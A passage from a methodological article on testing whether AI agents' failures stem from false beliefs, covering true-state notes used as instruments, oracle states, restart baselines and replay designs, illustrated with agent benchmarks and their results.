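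Finally, the experiment may be too small to detect a recovery. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), a review of experiments that give people information, recommends at least 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. That is about 7.5 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. Recoveries are often much larger and need fewer runs to detect, but an experiment with 30 runs per group can easily miss a rise of 10 points.

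### How much a corrected belief is worth

A note that corrects only some beliefs understates how much a correct belief matters. Suppose an experimenter assigns the two notes at random and finds the following:

| | Agent's belief is correct | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| True-state note | 85% | 62% |
| Neutral note | 15% | 27% |
| Difference | 70 points | 35 points |

The recovery is 35 points, but the note changed the agent's belief in only some of the runs. To estimate the effect of the belief itself, the experimenter can treat the note as an instrument, which in statistics is something that shifts a suspected cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. A standard example is a letter sent to randomly chosen doctors, reminding them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The letter can't prevent flu by itself, so if those doctors' patients have less flu, the extra vaccinations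 should be the reason.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, worked out what such experiments can establish when some people don't take the treatment that the experimenter intended. Their approach sorts people by how they would respond to the assignment. Out of 100 runs in this example, there would be three groups:

| Runs | Belief with the neutral note | Belief with the true-state note |
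|---|---|---|
| 15 | Correct | Correct |
| 70 | Wrong | Correct |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong |

The choice of note makes no difference to the belief in 30 of the runs. If the note works only through the belief, it can't change success in those runs either. All 35 extra successes must then come from the 70 runs in which it corrected the belief:

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.27}{0.85 - 0.15} = \frac{0.35}{0.70} = 0.50$$

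So correcting the belief raises the chance of success by an average of 50 percentage points in those 70 runs. This figure is the difference between two success rates, not the share of corrected runs that succeed.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The experimenter assigns the notes at random, or tries both from every saved point.
- The true-state note affects success only through the belief in question. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction.
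- The true-state note never turns a belief that would have been correct into a wrong one. An agent that suspects a trick and decides the opposite of what the note says would break this assumption.
- The true-state note really does change beliefs. Here the change is large, at 70 points.
- The belief check is accurate, and sorting beliefs into "correct" and "wrong" loses nothing important.

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, show that, under a suitable condition on how a valid instrument affects people, it gives the average effect for those whose treatment it changes. The 50 points therefore apply only to the 70 runs, not all 100. In the other 30, the effect of a correct belief could be anywhere between −100 and +100 points. The 70 runs contribute 35 points to the average over all 100, and the other 30 runs could add or subtract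 up to 30 points, so the average could be anywhere from 5 to 65 points.

The exclusion restriction is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that it is likely to fail for the people whose treatment the instrument doesn't change. An agent that already had the correct belief might hold it more firmly after reading the note and spend fewer steps checking it, and an agent that doesn't accept the note might still stop a repetitive search. Either effect could raise the success rate without changing the agent's belief from wrong to correct.

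Suppose 10 of the 35 points came by such side routes. Only 25 points then came from corrected beliefs:

$$\frac{0.35 - 0.10}{0.70} = \frac{0.25}{0.70} \approx 0.36$$

The estimate falls from 50 points to about 36, assuming the two contributions are additive. They might not be, for example if a more careful agent also makes better use of the corrected belief.

Side routes, where the note helps in some way other than correcting the belief, distort the estimate more when the note corrects few beliefs. If the note had corrected the belief in only 20 of 100 runs, side routes that raised the success rate by 10 points would inflate the estimate by $0.10/0.20$, or 50 points. A note that hardly changes beliefs is therefore a poor instrument, even if it improves success.

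An inaccurate belief check can instead make the estimate too low. If 20 of the 70 agents that appeared to be corrected were only repeating the note's words, the note corrected just 50 beliefs. Assuming the note affects success only by correcting beliefs, the effect would then be $0.35/0.50$, or 70 percentage points per corrected belief.

The data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose the intervention raises the success rate by 35 points but the rate of correct beliefs by only 20, a ratio of 1.75. This ratio is meant to estimate how much correcting a belief raises the probability of success, which cannot be more than 1. Unless chance explains the excess, either the intervention also raised success in some way other than correcting beliefs, or the belief check missed some corrections. The assumptions can still be wrong when the ratio is below 1.

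### Experiments that give people true facts

Economists face a similar problem when they study how people's beliefs affect their decisions. For instance, they can't change how much education raises wages, but they can tell students the size of the increase and see whether more of them stay in school. This changes only what the students believe. Haaland and colleagues review many such experiments, and several of the difficulties they describe also arise with agents.

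Some people overestimate how their income ranks against others' and some underestimate it, so telling them the correct figure moves their beliefs in opposite directions and the average may hardly change. Similarly, one browser agent may believe that a form went through when the page rejected it, and another may believe that the page rejected a form that went through. Telling them the truth should make the first try again and the second stop. Researchers can analyse these cases separately if they measure beliefs before the intervention.

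People tend to adjust their beliefs only part of the way towards new information, and the change can fade. In a study by Roth and Wohlfart, Americans who saw a professional forecast of the risk of recession closed about 32% of the gap between their own estimate and the forecast. Two weeks later the figure was 13%. Agents work on a shorter timescale, but an agent that has the correct belief right after reading a note about the true state could lose it twenty steps later, so a single early check may not be enough.

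Even a clear change in belief may not change behaviour. Alesina and colleagues gave people information that raised their estimate of the share of poor children who remain poor as adults by 9.7 percentage points, but it had essentially no average effect on the policies they supported. In an experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, information about incomes made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had increased, and again their policy preferences barely changed. These results belong in the top right cell of the table of four results, where the belief changes but what was supposed to depend on it does not.

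Other studies do find effects on behaviour. Bottan and Perez-Truglia used information as an instrument for homeowners' expectations about house prices. A one-percentage-point rise in the expected price reduced the probability of selling within six months by 2.5 percentage points.

Haaland and colleagues warn that such estimates can mislead because of "cross-learning", where a fact about one thing also changes beliefs about another. For example, people who learn about inflation also revise their expectations of economic growth, so if their spending then changes, researchers can't tell which belief was responsible. Cross-learning makes the survey experiment a fat-handed intervention in Eronen's sense and violates the exclusion restriction.

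One remedy is to give both groups the same information about the other variable, so that only the belief of interest differs between them. For example, if a note about the drawer might also teach the agent that drawers can be opened, the experimenter could say in both notes that drawers open and give the key's location in only one. Haaland and colleagues caution that extra information can distract from the main fact. They also recommend measuring the other beliefs, which here would mean asking the agent whether the drawer can be opened as well as where the key is.

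## Constructing the true state the agent is given

To write a true-state note, an experimenter has to know the true state and decide how much of it to include. Even in the simple kitchen example, an experimenter can write several accurate notes about the same key in the same drawer, and what a recovery shows depends on which note the agent was given.

### Sources of the oracle state

The simplest source of the true state is the program that runs the environment, as in ALFWorld. For web tasks, the database behind the site can supply it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes artificial websites whose pages all draw on stored records, with markers that specify which records each action reads and changes. The records show whether an order exists, even when a page looks like a confirmation. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) builds each site as a finite state machine, a system with fixed rules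 for moving from one state to the next. The state consists of the current page and a set of values for that page, and the agent sees only what the site displays.

These sources supply the world state. To get the information state, the experimenter also has to work out which beliefs the agent's history supports. In some environments, a program called a filter can do this exactly by applying the belief-update rule to each observation in turn. In others, a person or another language model has to read the history and judge.

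*ACCORD* examines failed runs by GPT-5-mini to see whether the facts the agent needed were already in its context when it took the wrong action. For 30 failures in ALFWorld, a text-matching script found the facts present in 20 runs and missing in 8. For 30 failures in AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 judged them present in 10 runs and missing in 11. The samples are small, but missing information was common enough in both that an experimenter shouldn't assume a wrong belief was the agent's mistake.

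### Two notes about the key

In the original story, the agent has read that Anna moved the key to the drawer. The key's location is the same in the world state and the information state, so telling the agent "The key is in the drawer" gives it only information it could already have known.

The two states differ if Anna moves the key while the agent is in the garden. The experimenter can restart such an agent from the moment it comes back and sees the bare table, with either of two accurate notes:

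- World state: "The key is in the drawer."
- Information state: "The key is no longer on the table. It may be on the shelf or in the drawer."

These invented success rates are for two agents that tend to fail in this situation:

| | Neutral note | Information-state note | World-state note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Agent B | 20% | 25% | 80% |

An experimenter who used only the world-state note would see both agents recover 60 points and might give both the same diagnosis. But Agent A does almost as well with a summary of its own evidence, so its main problem was that it hadn't taken in the bare table. Agent B gains little from the summary, so it needed a fact it had never observed, or a better way of searching for it.

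The world-state note is the right one for testing whether the agent could do the task if it knew the truth. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that an agent failed to update on what it saw. That requires a note containing only information the agent had already observed, and theirs may have included more.

### What counts as the agent's evidence

The experimenter has to work out the information state from the whole prompt, because the observations alone can leave out some of what the agent has been shown. The trained agents that Chen and Chen tested receive a list of permitted actions at every step. The list offers "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the agent is at that cabinet and the bowl is there, so it reveals the bowl's location. A version of Chen and Chen's search script that reads this list and ignores the observations solved all 134 unseen games, but only 18.7% of them when false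 "take" options were added at every location. Their strongest agent still solved 74.6% of the games with every observation blanked out.

A filter also needs a prior, which is a starting assumption about where things are likely to be. Kumar and colleagues took theirs from ALFWorld's game engine, giving equal probability to every place where the game can put an object. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, and the egg was already in the garbage can. Without access to the filter, the model used up its actions searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs. With access, it got a list of possible places, checked the more likely ones and then found the egg. The list contained knowledge of the game that was not in the agent's history, so that knowledge could be why an agent recovers when given such a list. One solution is to tell the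 agent at the start, in every condition, where the game can put things.

Even without a better prior, an information-state note can supply inferences the agent would otherwise have to make. "You saw the key on the table, and later the table was bare" only repeats observations, while "It may be on the shelf or in the drawer" is a conclusion from them. Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of help with two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. One version answered questions about what the agent had already seen, and otherwise replied that the agent had not yet observed it. The other also listed the places where an unseen object could still be. The models consistently did better with the list. An experimenter can try both kinds of note to find out whether an agent forgot an observation or failed to draw the conclusion.

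### Exact beliefs in BeliefTrack

In a small enough world, a program can compute the correct belief exactly. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a test in which a language model must state after every message which hypotheses are still possible. In its Rule Discovery task, the model gets a list of candidate rules and a series of number triples, each marked "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. The correct belief is the set of rules that agree with every answer so far, which a program finds by checking each rule against each triple.

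Here is the calculation for three of the rules and three triples:

| Triple and answer | Numbers ascend | Sum is over 10 | Largest minus smallest is at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 8, 1): no | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| (4, 5, 6): yes | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| (−1, 7, 8): yes | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |

Only the ascending rule remains. If a later message corrects the first answer to "yes", the ascending rule no longer fits, because 3, 8, 1 don't ascend. The sum rule, which the old answer had eliminated, is then the only one left. The program can restore a discarded rule because it starts again from the corrected evidence. The second task, Circuit Diagnosis, works the same way, with possible circuit faults as the candidates and instrument readings as the evidence.

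Xu and colleagues measured three kinds of failure: changing a belief when new evidence gives no reason to, failing to revise it after a correction, and giving in to irrelevant remarks, such as a confident assertion that a wrong rule is right. They tried each case three times and counted it as a failure if any attempt went wrong. Qwen2.5-7B failed in at least 97% of cases on every measure. The results for the newer Qwen3.5-9B were:

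| Failure | Rule Discovery | Circuit Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a belief without reason | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Did not revise after a correction | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Gave in to irrelevant remarks | 83.7% | 95.4% |

Larger models also made mistakes. In a pilot with 135 Rule Discovery examples containing irrelevant remarks, the error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

Instructions on how to track the evidence gave mixed results and sometimes made Qwen3.5-9B worse. Reinforcement learning worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded the two smaller models for how much their stated set of hypotheses overlapped with the correct set, which reduced failure rates by 70.9% on average. Some of the improvement carried over to the task the model had not trained on. For example, training on Rule Discovery reduced Qwen3.5-9B's failures to revise in Circuit Diagnosis from 62.7%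 to 21.4%.

They also changed the untrained model's activations directly, adding the average difference between its activations and the trained model's. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average. That figure overstates the effect, because they chose the best settings on the same Rule Discovery cases they used to measure it. In Circuit Diagnosis, where they reused those settings, the reductions were between 12.8% and 23.5%.

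The models in BeliefTrack report beliefs but never act on them, so the test can show that a model's belief is wrong but not that the wrong belief would make it fail a task.

### STOCKTAKE's supply task

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) combined an exact filter with a task that requires action. A language model runs the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total costs down. It starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while shipping it by air costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. An agent that anticipates a problem can therefore protect itself cheaply.

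Six hidden processes drive the costs: customer demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves at random between normal and bad conditions, whatever the agent does. The agent sees only symptoms on a weekly dashboard, and some of these are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm in its first week. Every week the agent must place an order, which can be zero, and explain it in writing. These explanations record what the agent says it believes.

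Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two fixed policies that face the same events. The simple policy orders enough each week to bring stock up to a set level and ignores all the symptoms. The reference policy runs an exact filter for each of the six processes, using only the dashboard that the agent also receives. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the cheapest. The agent's score is

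$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $C$ is the total cost over the 26 weeks. A score of 0 matches the simple policy and 1 matches the reference policy. In one game, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a score of $562/2169$, or 0.26.

Earlier tests of this kind often used a reference policy that could see the hidden state, so a low score could mean either that the agent lacked information or that it used its information badly. Deb and Krishnan's reference policy instead applies an exact filter to the same dashboard the agent sees. They argue that any shortfall therefore comes from how the agent acts on its beliefs, but the agent may also draw worse conclusions from the dashboard than the filter does. As they disclose, the filter is also given the true probabilities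 of each change, while the agent has only a description in words.

Their argument therefore depends on separately measuring what the agents believed. Another language model read each weekly explanation and listed which of the six processes the agent described as a current problem. Each model played 50 games, which contained 283 spells of trouble in total.

| Model | Spells of trouble named | Average delay | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple policy | Named-trouble weeks that ran out of stock |
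|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The models recognised problems about equally often, but their costs differed widely. Although Grok and DeepSeek named problems fastest, they did worse on average than a policy that ignores every symptom.

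The last column is Deb and Krishnan's "knowing-doing rate", the share of weeks in which the agent correctly named a problem and ran out of stock anyway. In games with long port congestion and rising demand, it was between 34% and 43%. But it is a poor measure of failure to act. Agents ran out of stock less often in the bad weeks they failed to diagnose (11% to 19%), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. The rate also doesn't capture overreaction. DeepSeek responded to a canal closure that lasted only two weeks by fixing its freight price for four weeks, flying units in, and ordering 80 more when 117 were already on the way. It scored −1.45 in that game.

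Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another game. It recognised port congestion in week 16. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing by sea because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a correct diagnosis followed by a bad decision. But the agent also seems to have held a false belief about how soon the units would be available, since an agent can identify a problem correctly without knowing how bad it is or how long it will last.

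A belief intervention could help settle this. The experimenter could turn the filter's weekly information state into a note, such as "The port is almost certainly congested, with about an 85% chance of staying so next week." If costs then fell towards those of the reference policy, poor estimates would be a plausible cause. If costs barely changed even though the agent accepted the figures, its decisions would more likely be the problem. Deb and Krishnan didn't run this condition, but their agents could buy similar information, the true state of the canal for $30 or of the supplier for $25. Because the agents chose when to buy, comparing weeks with and without a purchase wouldn't be a fair test, but an experimenter could give out the same reports at random.

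### Notes that contain the plan

A note can be limited to true statements and still do the agent's planning. These four all concern the same key:

| Note | What is left for the agent to work out |
|---|---|
| "The drawer holds the key." | That it needs the key now, and how to get it |
| "The key you need is in the drawer, which is shut." | That it should open the drawer first |
| "The key is still to be fetched from the drawer." | Which commands will fetch it |
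| "Next, open the drawer and take the key." | Nothing, until it has the key |

An agent that knew where the key was but planned badly might fail with the first note and succeed with the third. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that a false belief had caused the failure.

A note meant to describe the true state can easily end up telling the agent what to do. Wang and colleagues compared several formats in which agents write down their own beliefs, using the example of an agent that holds an apple and has to put it in a closed fridge. In the plainest format, the agent writes that the fridge is closed and that it is holding the apple. Another format adds what remains to be done. In a third, the agent names a possible action, "Open the fridge", and predicts the result. All three could pass as descriptions of the agent's situation, but an experimenter who used the third for a true-state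 note would be giving the agent its next action. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using separate oracles for the current state and for the next step of the plan.

To check whether a true-state note reveals the next action, the experimenter can give a separate program the note and the list of available commands, without the history or the task instruction, and have it choose a command. If the program picks the right command much more often than it does with a neutral note, the true-state note contains part of the plan.

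The instruction has to be left out because, in a Markov process, a good planner given the goal and the full world state never needs the history. A planner with the instruction could pass using any complete and accurate note, even one that only described the room. Without the instruction, it has no basis for choosing the key over the other objects in the room unless the note provides one.

### Choosing which facts to include

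"The drawer holds the key" would probably fail this check as well. It mentions only one object and one place, so a program that opened whatever the note mentioned would choose correctly, even though the note contains no plan. The agent can see what matters because the note leaves out the rest of the kitchen. Normally the agent has to work that out, and Wang and colleagues' instructions for written beliefs explicitly require it to leave out irrelevant objects.

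The problem is worse if the experimenter chooses the facts after reading the failed run. A note that corrects the one thing the agent got wrong also tells it where its mistake was. A safer method is to fix the contents in advance and use the same template for every run. For the house, the template could give the location of every movable object in the room and say whether each container is open or shut:

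"The cup is on the shelf. The key is in the drawer. The spoon is on the table. The drawer is shut."

With a complete list, the agent still has to notice that the key is the object it needs, but in a large environment the list could be so long that the agent overlooks the important fact again. *ACCORD* suggests that agents miss facts they have already received partly because the facts appeared many steps earlier or are buried in long replies full of irrelevant details. A short note removes both difficulties, so recovery might only show that the agent couldn't find the fact in a long text. That explanation becomes more likely if the agent recovers with the short note but not with the full list.

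### Web and office tasks

Most of these methods need an environment that the experimenter built or can fully inspect. *State2State* (2026), which creates training tasks from agents' exploration, notes that the underlying state of many interactive environments is inaccessible. It uses observations instead, and keeps only those that recur in all three replays of the same actions. This is a reasonable way to define a training goal, but it can't reveal an error that the page hides. If a site displays "Order received" and then loses the order, the observation is repeatable, but the agent's belief that the order went through is false.

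The database doesn't always contain everything the agent needs to know. *ACCORD* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. The database shows what is in the cart, but not whether the user wants those three items as well. Office work raises many such questions, such as which draft is final or whether a manager's "looks fine" was an approval. Two careful annotators could disagree about the true state, and a note with one annotator's answer would give the agent an interpretation of the task.

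The relevant facts also depend on how the agent approaches the task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides a correct sequence of actions for each of its web tasks, which a program generates from templates, but acknowledges that other solutions may be just as short. A note with the facts needed for one solution would steer the agent towards it and might be useless to an agent halfway through another. Rakhsha and colleagues, who used small artificial games for their oracles, say that in real applications such annotation is "often intractable or ill-defined".

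For realistic tasks, experimenters can limit the note to a single fact that they can verify, such as whether the server accepted a form. The test then covers only the agent's belief about that fact. Even a note this limited may be impossible outside a prepared experiment, because a truthful note requires a verified correct value. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that a deployed system may not have one.

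## Choosing failures, resuming the run and counting recoveries

The experimenter needs failed runs in which to insert the true-state note. But selecting runs because they failed makes any note look helpful, even one that has no effect.

### Failed runs improve on their own

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, and the experimenter collects 100 of its failed runs. If those failures were bad luck, about 40 of the 100 would succeed on a plain rerun. If the experimenter adds the note and sees 45 successes, the note has added only about 5. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, because cases selected for unusually bad results tend to do better next time even without any intervention.

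When some tasks are harder than others, the experimenter can't tell from the agent's overall success rate how many failed runs would succeed if repeated. Suppose the agent always fails half of its tasks and solves the other half 80% of the time, which again makes 40% overall. If it tries 100 tasks once each, about 60 runs fail, 50 of them on tasks it can't do. If those 60 were rerun, only about 8 would succeed, or 13%. The experimenter has to measure this baseline by rerunning the same failures without the note.

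Measured baseline recovery rates vary widely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, gave an agent up to three more tries, without help, at 123 customer-service tasks it had failed, and it solved 53 of them (43%). Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, did the same with 536 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents on web tasks, and only 6.9% succeeded. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns reasoning problems rather than agents, retrying without a diagnosis of the error rescued 15.1% of 1,068 failures and retrying with one rescued 18.5%, so the diagnosis added only 3.4 percentage points.

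Successful runs get worse for the same reason. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successes three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

### Screening for failures that recur

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, reduced the problem by keeping only failures that usually recurred. Their agents handled refunds, cancellations and stock corrections in a simulated online shop. A failure qualified if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. Canale and Soulis then restarted each qualifying run five times, just before its first irreversible action, and dropped it if more than one restart succeeded. This left 62 failures, for which only 3.5% of restarts succeeded on average.

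When they restarted the same 62 runs from randomly chosen steps, however, 27.7% succeeded. An earlier restart probably gives the agent another chance to read something it had missed. The baseline depends on the restart point, so the control has to start from the same step as the run with the note.

Screening results depend partly on luck. A run with a true 40% chance of success per restart has a 34% chance of succeeding at most once in five restarts. The control therefore needs fresh restarts and can't reuse the screening attempts, because the experimenter kept the run for doing badly in them.

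Screening also limits the experiment to failures that recur reliably. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which solved about 92% of the tasks. In 210 attempts they found only three that recurred, and they could use none of them because restarts succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. A recovery measured on reliably recurring failures is weak evidence about the occasional failures that make up most of a capable agent's errors.

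### Why removing the randomness doesn't help

Experimenters can set a model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the highest-scoring next token. A plain rerun should then fail exactly as before, so any success after the note might seem to be due to the note.

In practice, reruns on hosted models differ even at temperature 0, because of rounding in the arithmetic and because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Luan and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, and their full reruns reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time.

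Perfect repeatability would not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent should open the drawer but scores "search the table" slightly higher than "open the drawer". It will search the table every time it reads that exact history. But any added sentence, even one about the weather, changes the model's input and may raise the drawer's score above the table's. The plain rerun's 0% success rate doesn't show how close the agent was to succeeding. A fair comparison needs a neutral note, preferably several with different wordings, because under deterministic decoding each wording gives only one result per run.

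### Scoring an action, a frozen transcript or a live run

The simplest test scores only the agent's next action after the note. It doesn't require a working environment, but it can overcount or undercount recoveries. It counts an agent that opens the drawer as recovered, even if the agent then forgets about the door. It also counts an agent that first looks around the room as a failure, although that agent might have gone on to succeed.

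The experimenter can also edit a frozen transcript by changing one entry, keeping the later entries as recorded, and asking the agent for its final answer. But the later entries result from the old belief. If the note about the drawer comes before a recorded search of the table, the agent reads a history in which it seems to have ignored the note.

To find out whether the agent would have completed the task, the experimenter has to restore the environment and let the agent continue live. Canale and Soulis do this by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each observation matches the original exactly. They then replace one action, let the same agent finish the task five times, and compare this with five continuations after the original action. The same design works with notes. For $n$ failed runs, with $k$ restarts of each run per note, the recovery is

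$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_{ij}^{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_{ij}^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if restart $j$ of run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Live websites are harder to restore. Luan and colleagues restart the whole system and feed it the recorded results of every model call and web request until it reaches the chosen step. This rebuilt the history exactly in all cases, but the original failure recurred in only 81% of continuations. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay. Restoring the agent's text also doesn't restore the world, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* examines this mismatch.

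### False evidence in a search agent

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) used live continuation to plant errors in runs that had gone well. Their agents answered questions that take several searches, such as naming the president of a country that the agent must first identify. In one set of experiments, the researchers changed a fact in the documents returned by one search, then let the agent continue. The document collection itself stayed correct, so this was a belief intervention that aimed to give the agent a false belief.

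The agents often recovered from the false fact, answering correctly in 71% of cases when it was in the first search, 70% when it was in the second and 27% when it was in the third. An agent that can search again may therefore correct a false belief before the belief leads to a wrong answer.

In the failed runs, Pothuru and colleagues tested whether they could identify the altered search by repairing one search at a time. They started with the first and stopped as soon as a repair produced the right answer. In the frozen version, they kept the other searches as recorded and made the agent answer. In the live version, the agent continued from the repaired search.

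| Altered search | Failed runs | Identified by frozen repair | Identified by live repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 88% | 92% |
| Second | 51 | 59% | 14% |

Live repair probably did badly on the second search because restarting from the first lets the agent redo the second too, now with correct documents. The run then succeeds, and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause of the failure. Shah also notes that restarting from an early step gives the agent a new chance at every later decision. A live continuation therefore shows whether the agent can succeed from a given step, but this doesn't establish whether that step was at fault. A neutral note at the same step gives the agent the same new chances, so comparing the results of the two notes removes the effect of those chances.

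Pothuru and colleagues did not restart their correct runs unaltered, and they acknowledge that they need this control. Some of the failures they attribute to false evidence might have happened anyway. When Luan and colleagues reran successful runs, more than half failed.

### Counting the best of many attempts

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) try to repair failed runs by editing a single step. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step. The steps after the edit then run again, and the edited step counts as responsible for the failure if any of the three corrections leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), with rates from 21.9% on a set of difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics.

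These figures are hard to interpret because the experiment has no reruns without corrections for comparison. Suppose a run has five steps and each new attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. Trying three corrections at each step gives 15 attempts, and at least one of them will succeed by luck 54% of the time.

Two other features make the repair rate look higher than one should expect from a belief intervention. The model that proposed the corrections also saw the right answer, and withholding that answer lowered the repair rate on the difficult search questions by 21 percentage points. For web tasks, a model predicted whether the edited run would succeed, with no actual rerun. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two web benchmarks and estimated the precision of these predictions at 91% and 86%.

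The same inflation affects a belief intervention if the experimenter tries several notes or restart points and reports the best result. The experimenter can avoid this by averaging over all of them, or by choosing with one set of restarts and measuring with a new set. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used the second method on 30 failed ALFWorld runs. At a chosen step in each run, Zhang tried four alternative actions 16 times each and picked the one with the most successes. In new restarts, the chosen actions succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action repeated from the same step (interval 0.6 to 20.6 points).

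### When to insert the note

The experimenter can insert the note as early as the step where the belief first becomes false, or as late as the last step from which the agent can still succeed. An early note tests the whole effect of the false belief, including any damage it causes later in the run. But starting early also gives the agent more time to recover by luck without the note, which raises the baseline. Inserting the note late lowers the baseline but tests only whether the correction still helps at that point.

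In Canale and Soulis's data, the baseline varies with where the chosen step falls in the run. They asked 13 language models to read failed runs and choose a step and a corrected action. Repeating the original action led to success 19% of the time when the chosen step was in the first quarter of a run and 2% of the time when it was in the third. The corrections raised success by 47 percentage points in the first quarter and 27 in the third, but the two groups contain different failures, so timing may not explain the gap.

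Shah's method for finding the last useful step is to restart the run repeatedly from each step, without a note, and pick the latest step at which the restarts still clearly improve the outcome. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. It may be too early for a belief intervention, because an agent convinced that the key is on the table might never recover by itself but could still succeed with a note. The experimenter should instead check whether the goal is still reachable in the environment.

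Choosing the restart step carefully may not help much. Zhang compared steps picked by scoring methods with steps picked at random, using the same rule to choose the new action. Two of the methods did 3.3 points better than random steps, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the advantage is unclear. Fixing a simple rule in advance, such as restarting at the first step where a belief check detects the error, avoids suspicion that the experimenter picked the steps that worked.

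### Once or at every step

Zhao and colleagues measured how long agents stick to a correction. They used AgentTether, a system that diagnoses a failed run and puts guidance at the start of the next attempt. In 173 guided attempts, they recorded when the agent first broke an instruction, for example by using a tool it had been told to avoid. Right after the guidance, agents were still following it in 99% of attempts. This fell to 71% by step 5 and below 50% at step 13.

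Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents follow a correct diagnosis at first and then drift back to their earlier behaviour. Their curve can only fall, because an attempt that breaks one instruction counts as lost from then on, even if the agent returns to the guidance. The guidance also consisted of instructions, and agents may hold on to facts better. Still, reminders of the guidance during the run helped:

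| Help given | Failed tasks solved, out of 123 | Banking tasks solved, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| None, up to three retries | 53 | 22 |
| Guidance at the start | 74 | 39 |
| Guidance and reminders | 85 | 49 |

In banking, where the runs are longest, the agent completed 13 tasks with reminders that it had failed with guidance alone, but failed 3 that it had completed with guidance alone. It received an average of 29 reminders on each of those 3 tasks, compared with 11 on each of the 13. Zhao and colleagues suggest that constant warnings made the agent keep changing its plan. Reminders also lost their effect over time in Anthropic's replays of harmful runs.

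A single note may make a false belief look less important than it was, if the agent loses the correction before using it. Repeating the note at every step tests whether the agent would have succeeded if it had held the correct belief throughout. The experimenter then has to update the note as the world changes, because "The key is in the drawer" becomes false once the agent takes the key. The neutral note has to appear just as often, since repeated interruptions can change what an agent does. Running the experiment with both single and repeated notes shows whether the agent needs to be told the fact once or reminded constantly.

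### Irreversible errors and step limits

If a false belief has done irreversible damage, the experimenter has to restart the run from a point before the damage. Canale and Soulis treat five kinds of action as irreversible, and an experimenter can restart before any of them: refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the agent's declaration that it has finished. Restoring the agent's history in a live system doesn't unsend an email, so Shah uses simulated tools.

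Step limits can also decide the result. If an agent has a limit of 30 steps and restarts at step 25, it may know where the key is but run out of steps before it reaches the door. Resetting the step count avoids this, but also gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck. Either choice is reasonable if runs with either note get the same number of steps. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit is also useful. If the neutral-note runs then recover as often as the true-state runs, the true-state note mainly saved the agent time.

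Canale and Soulis excluded runs that had reached the step limit, because one corrected action can't fix general inefficiency. For a belief intervention, the same rule would exclude some of the most relevant cases, such as an agent that searches the table until it runs out of steps.

### Restarts, tasks and intervals

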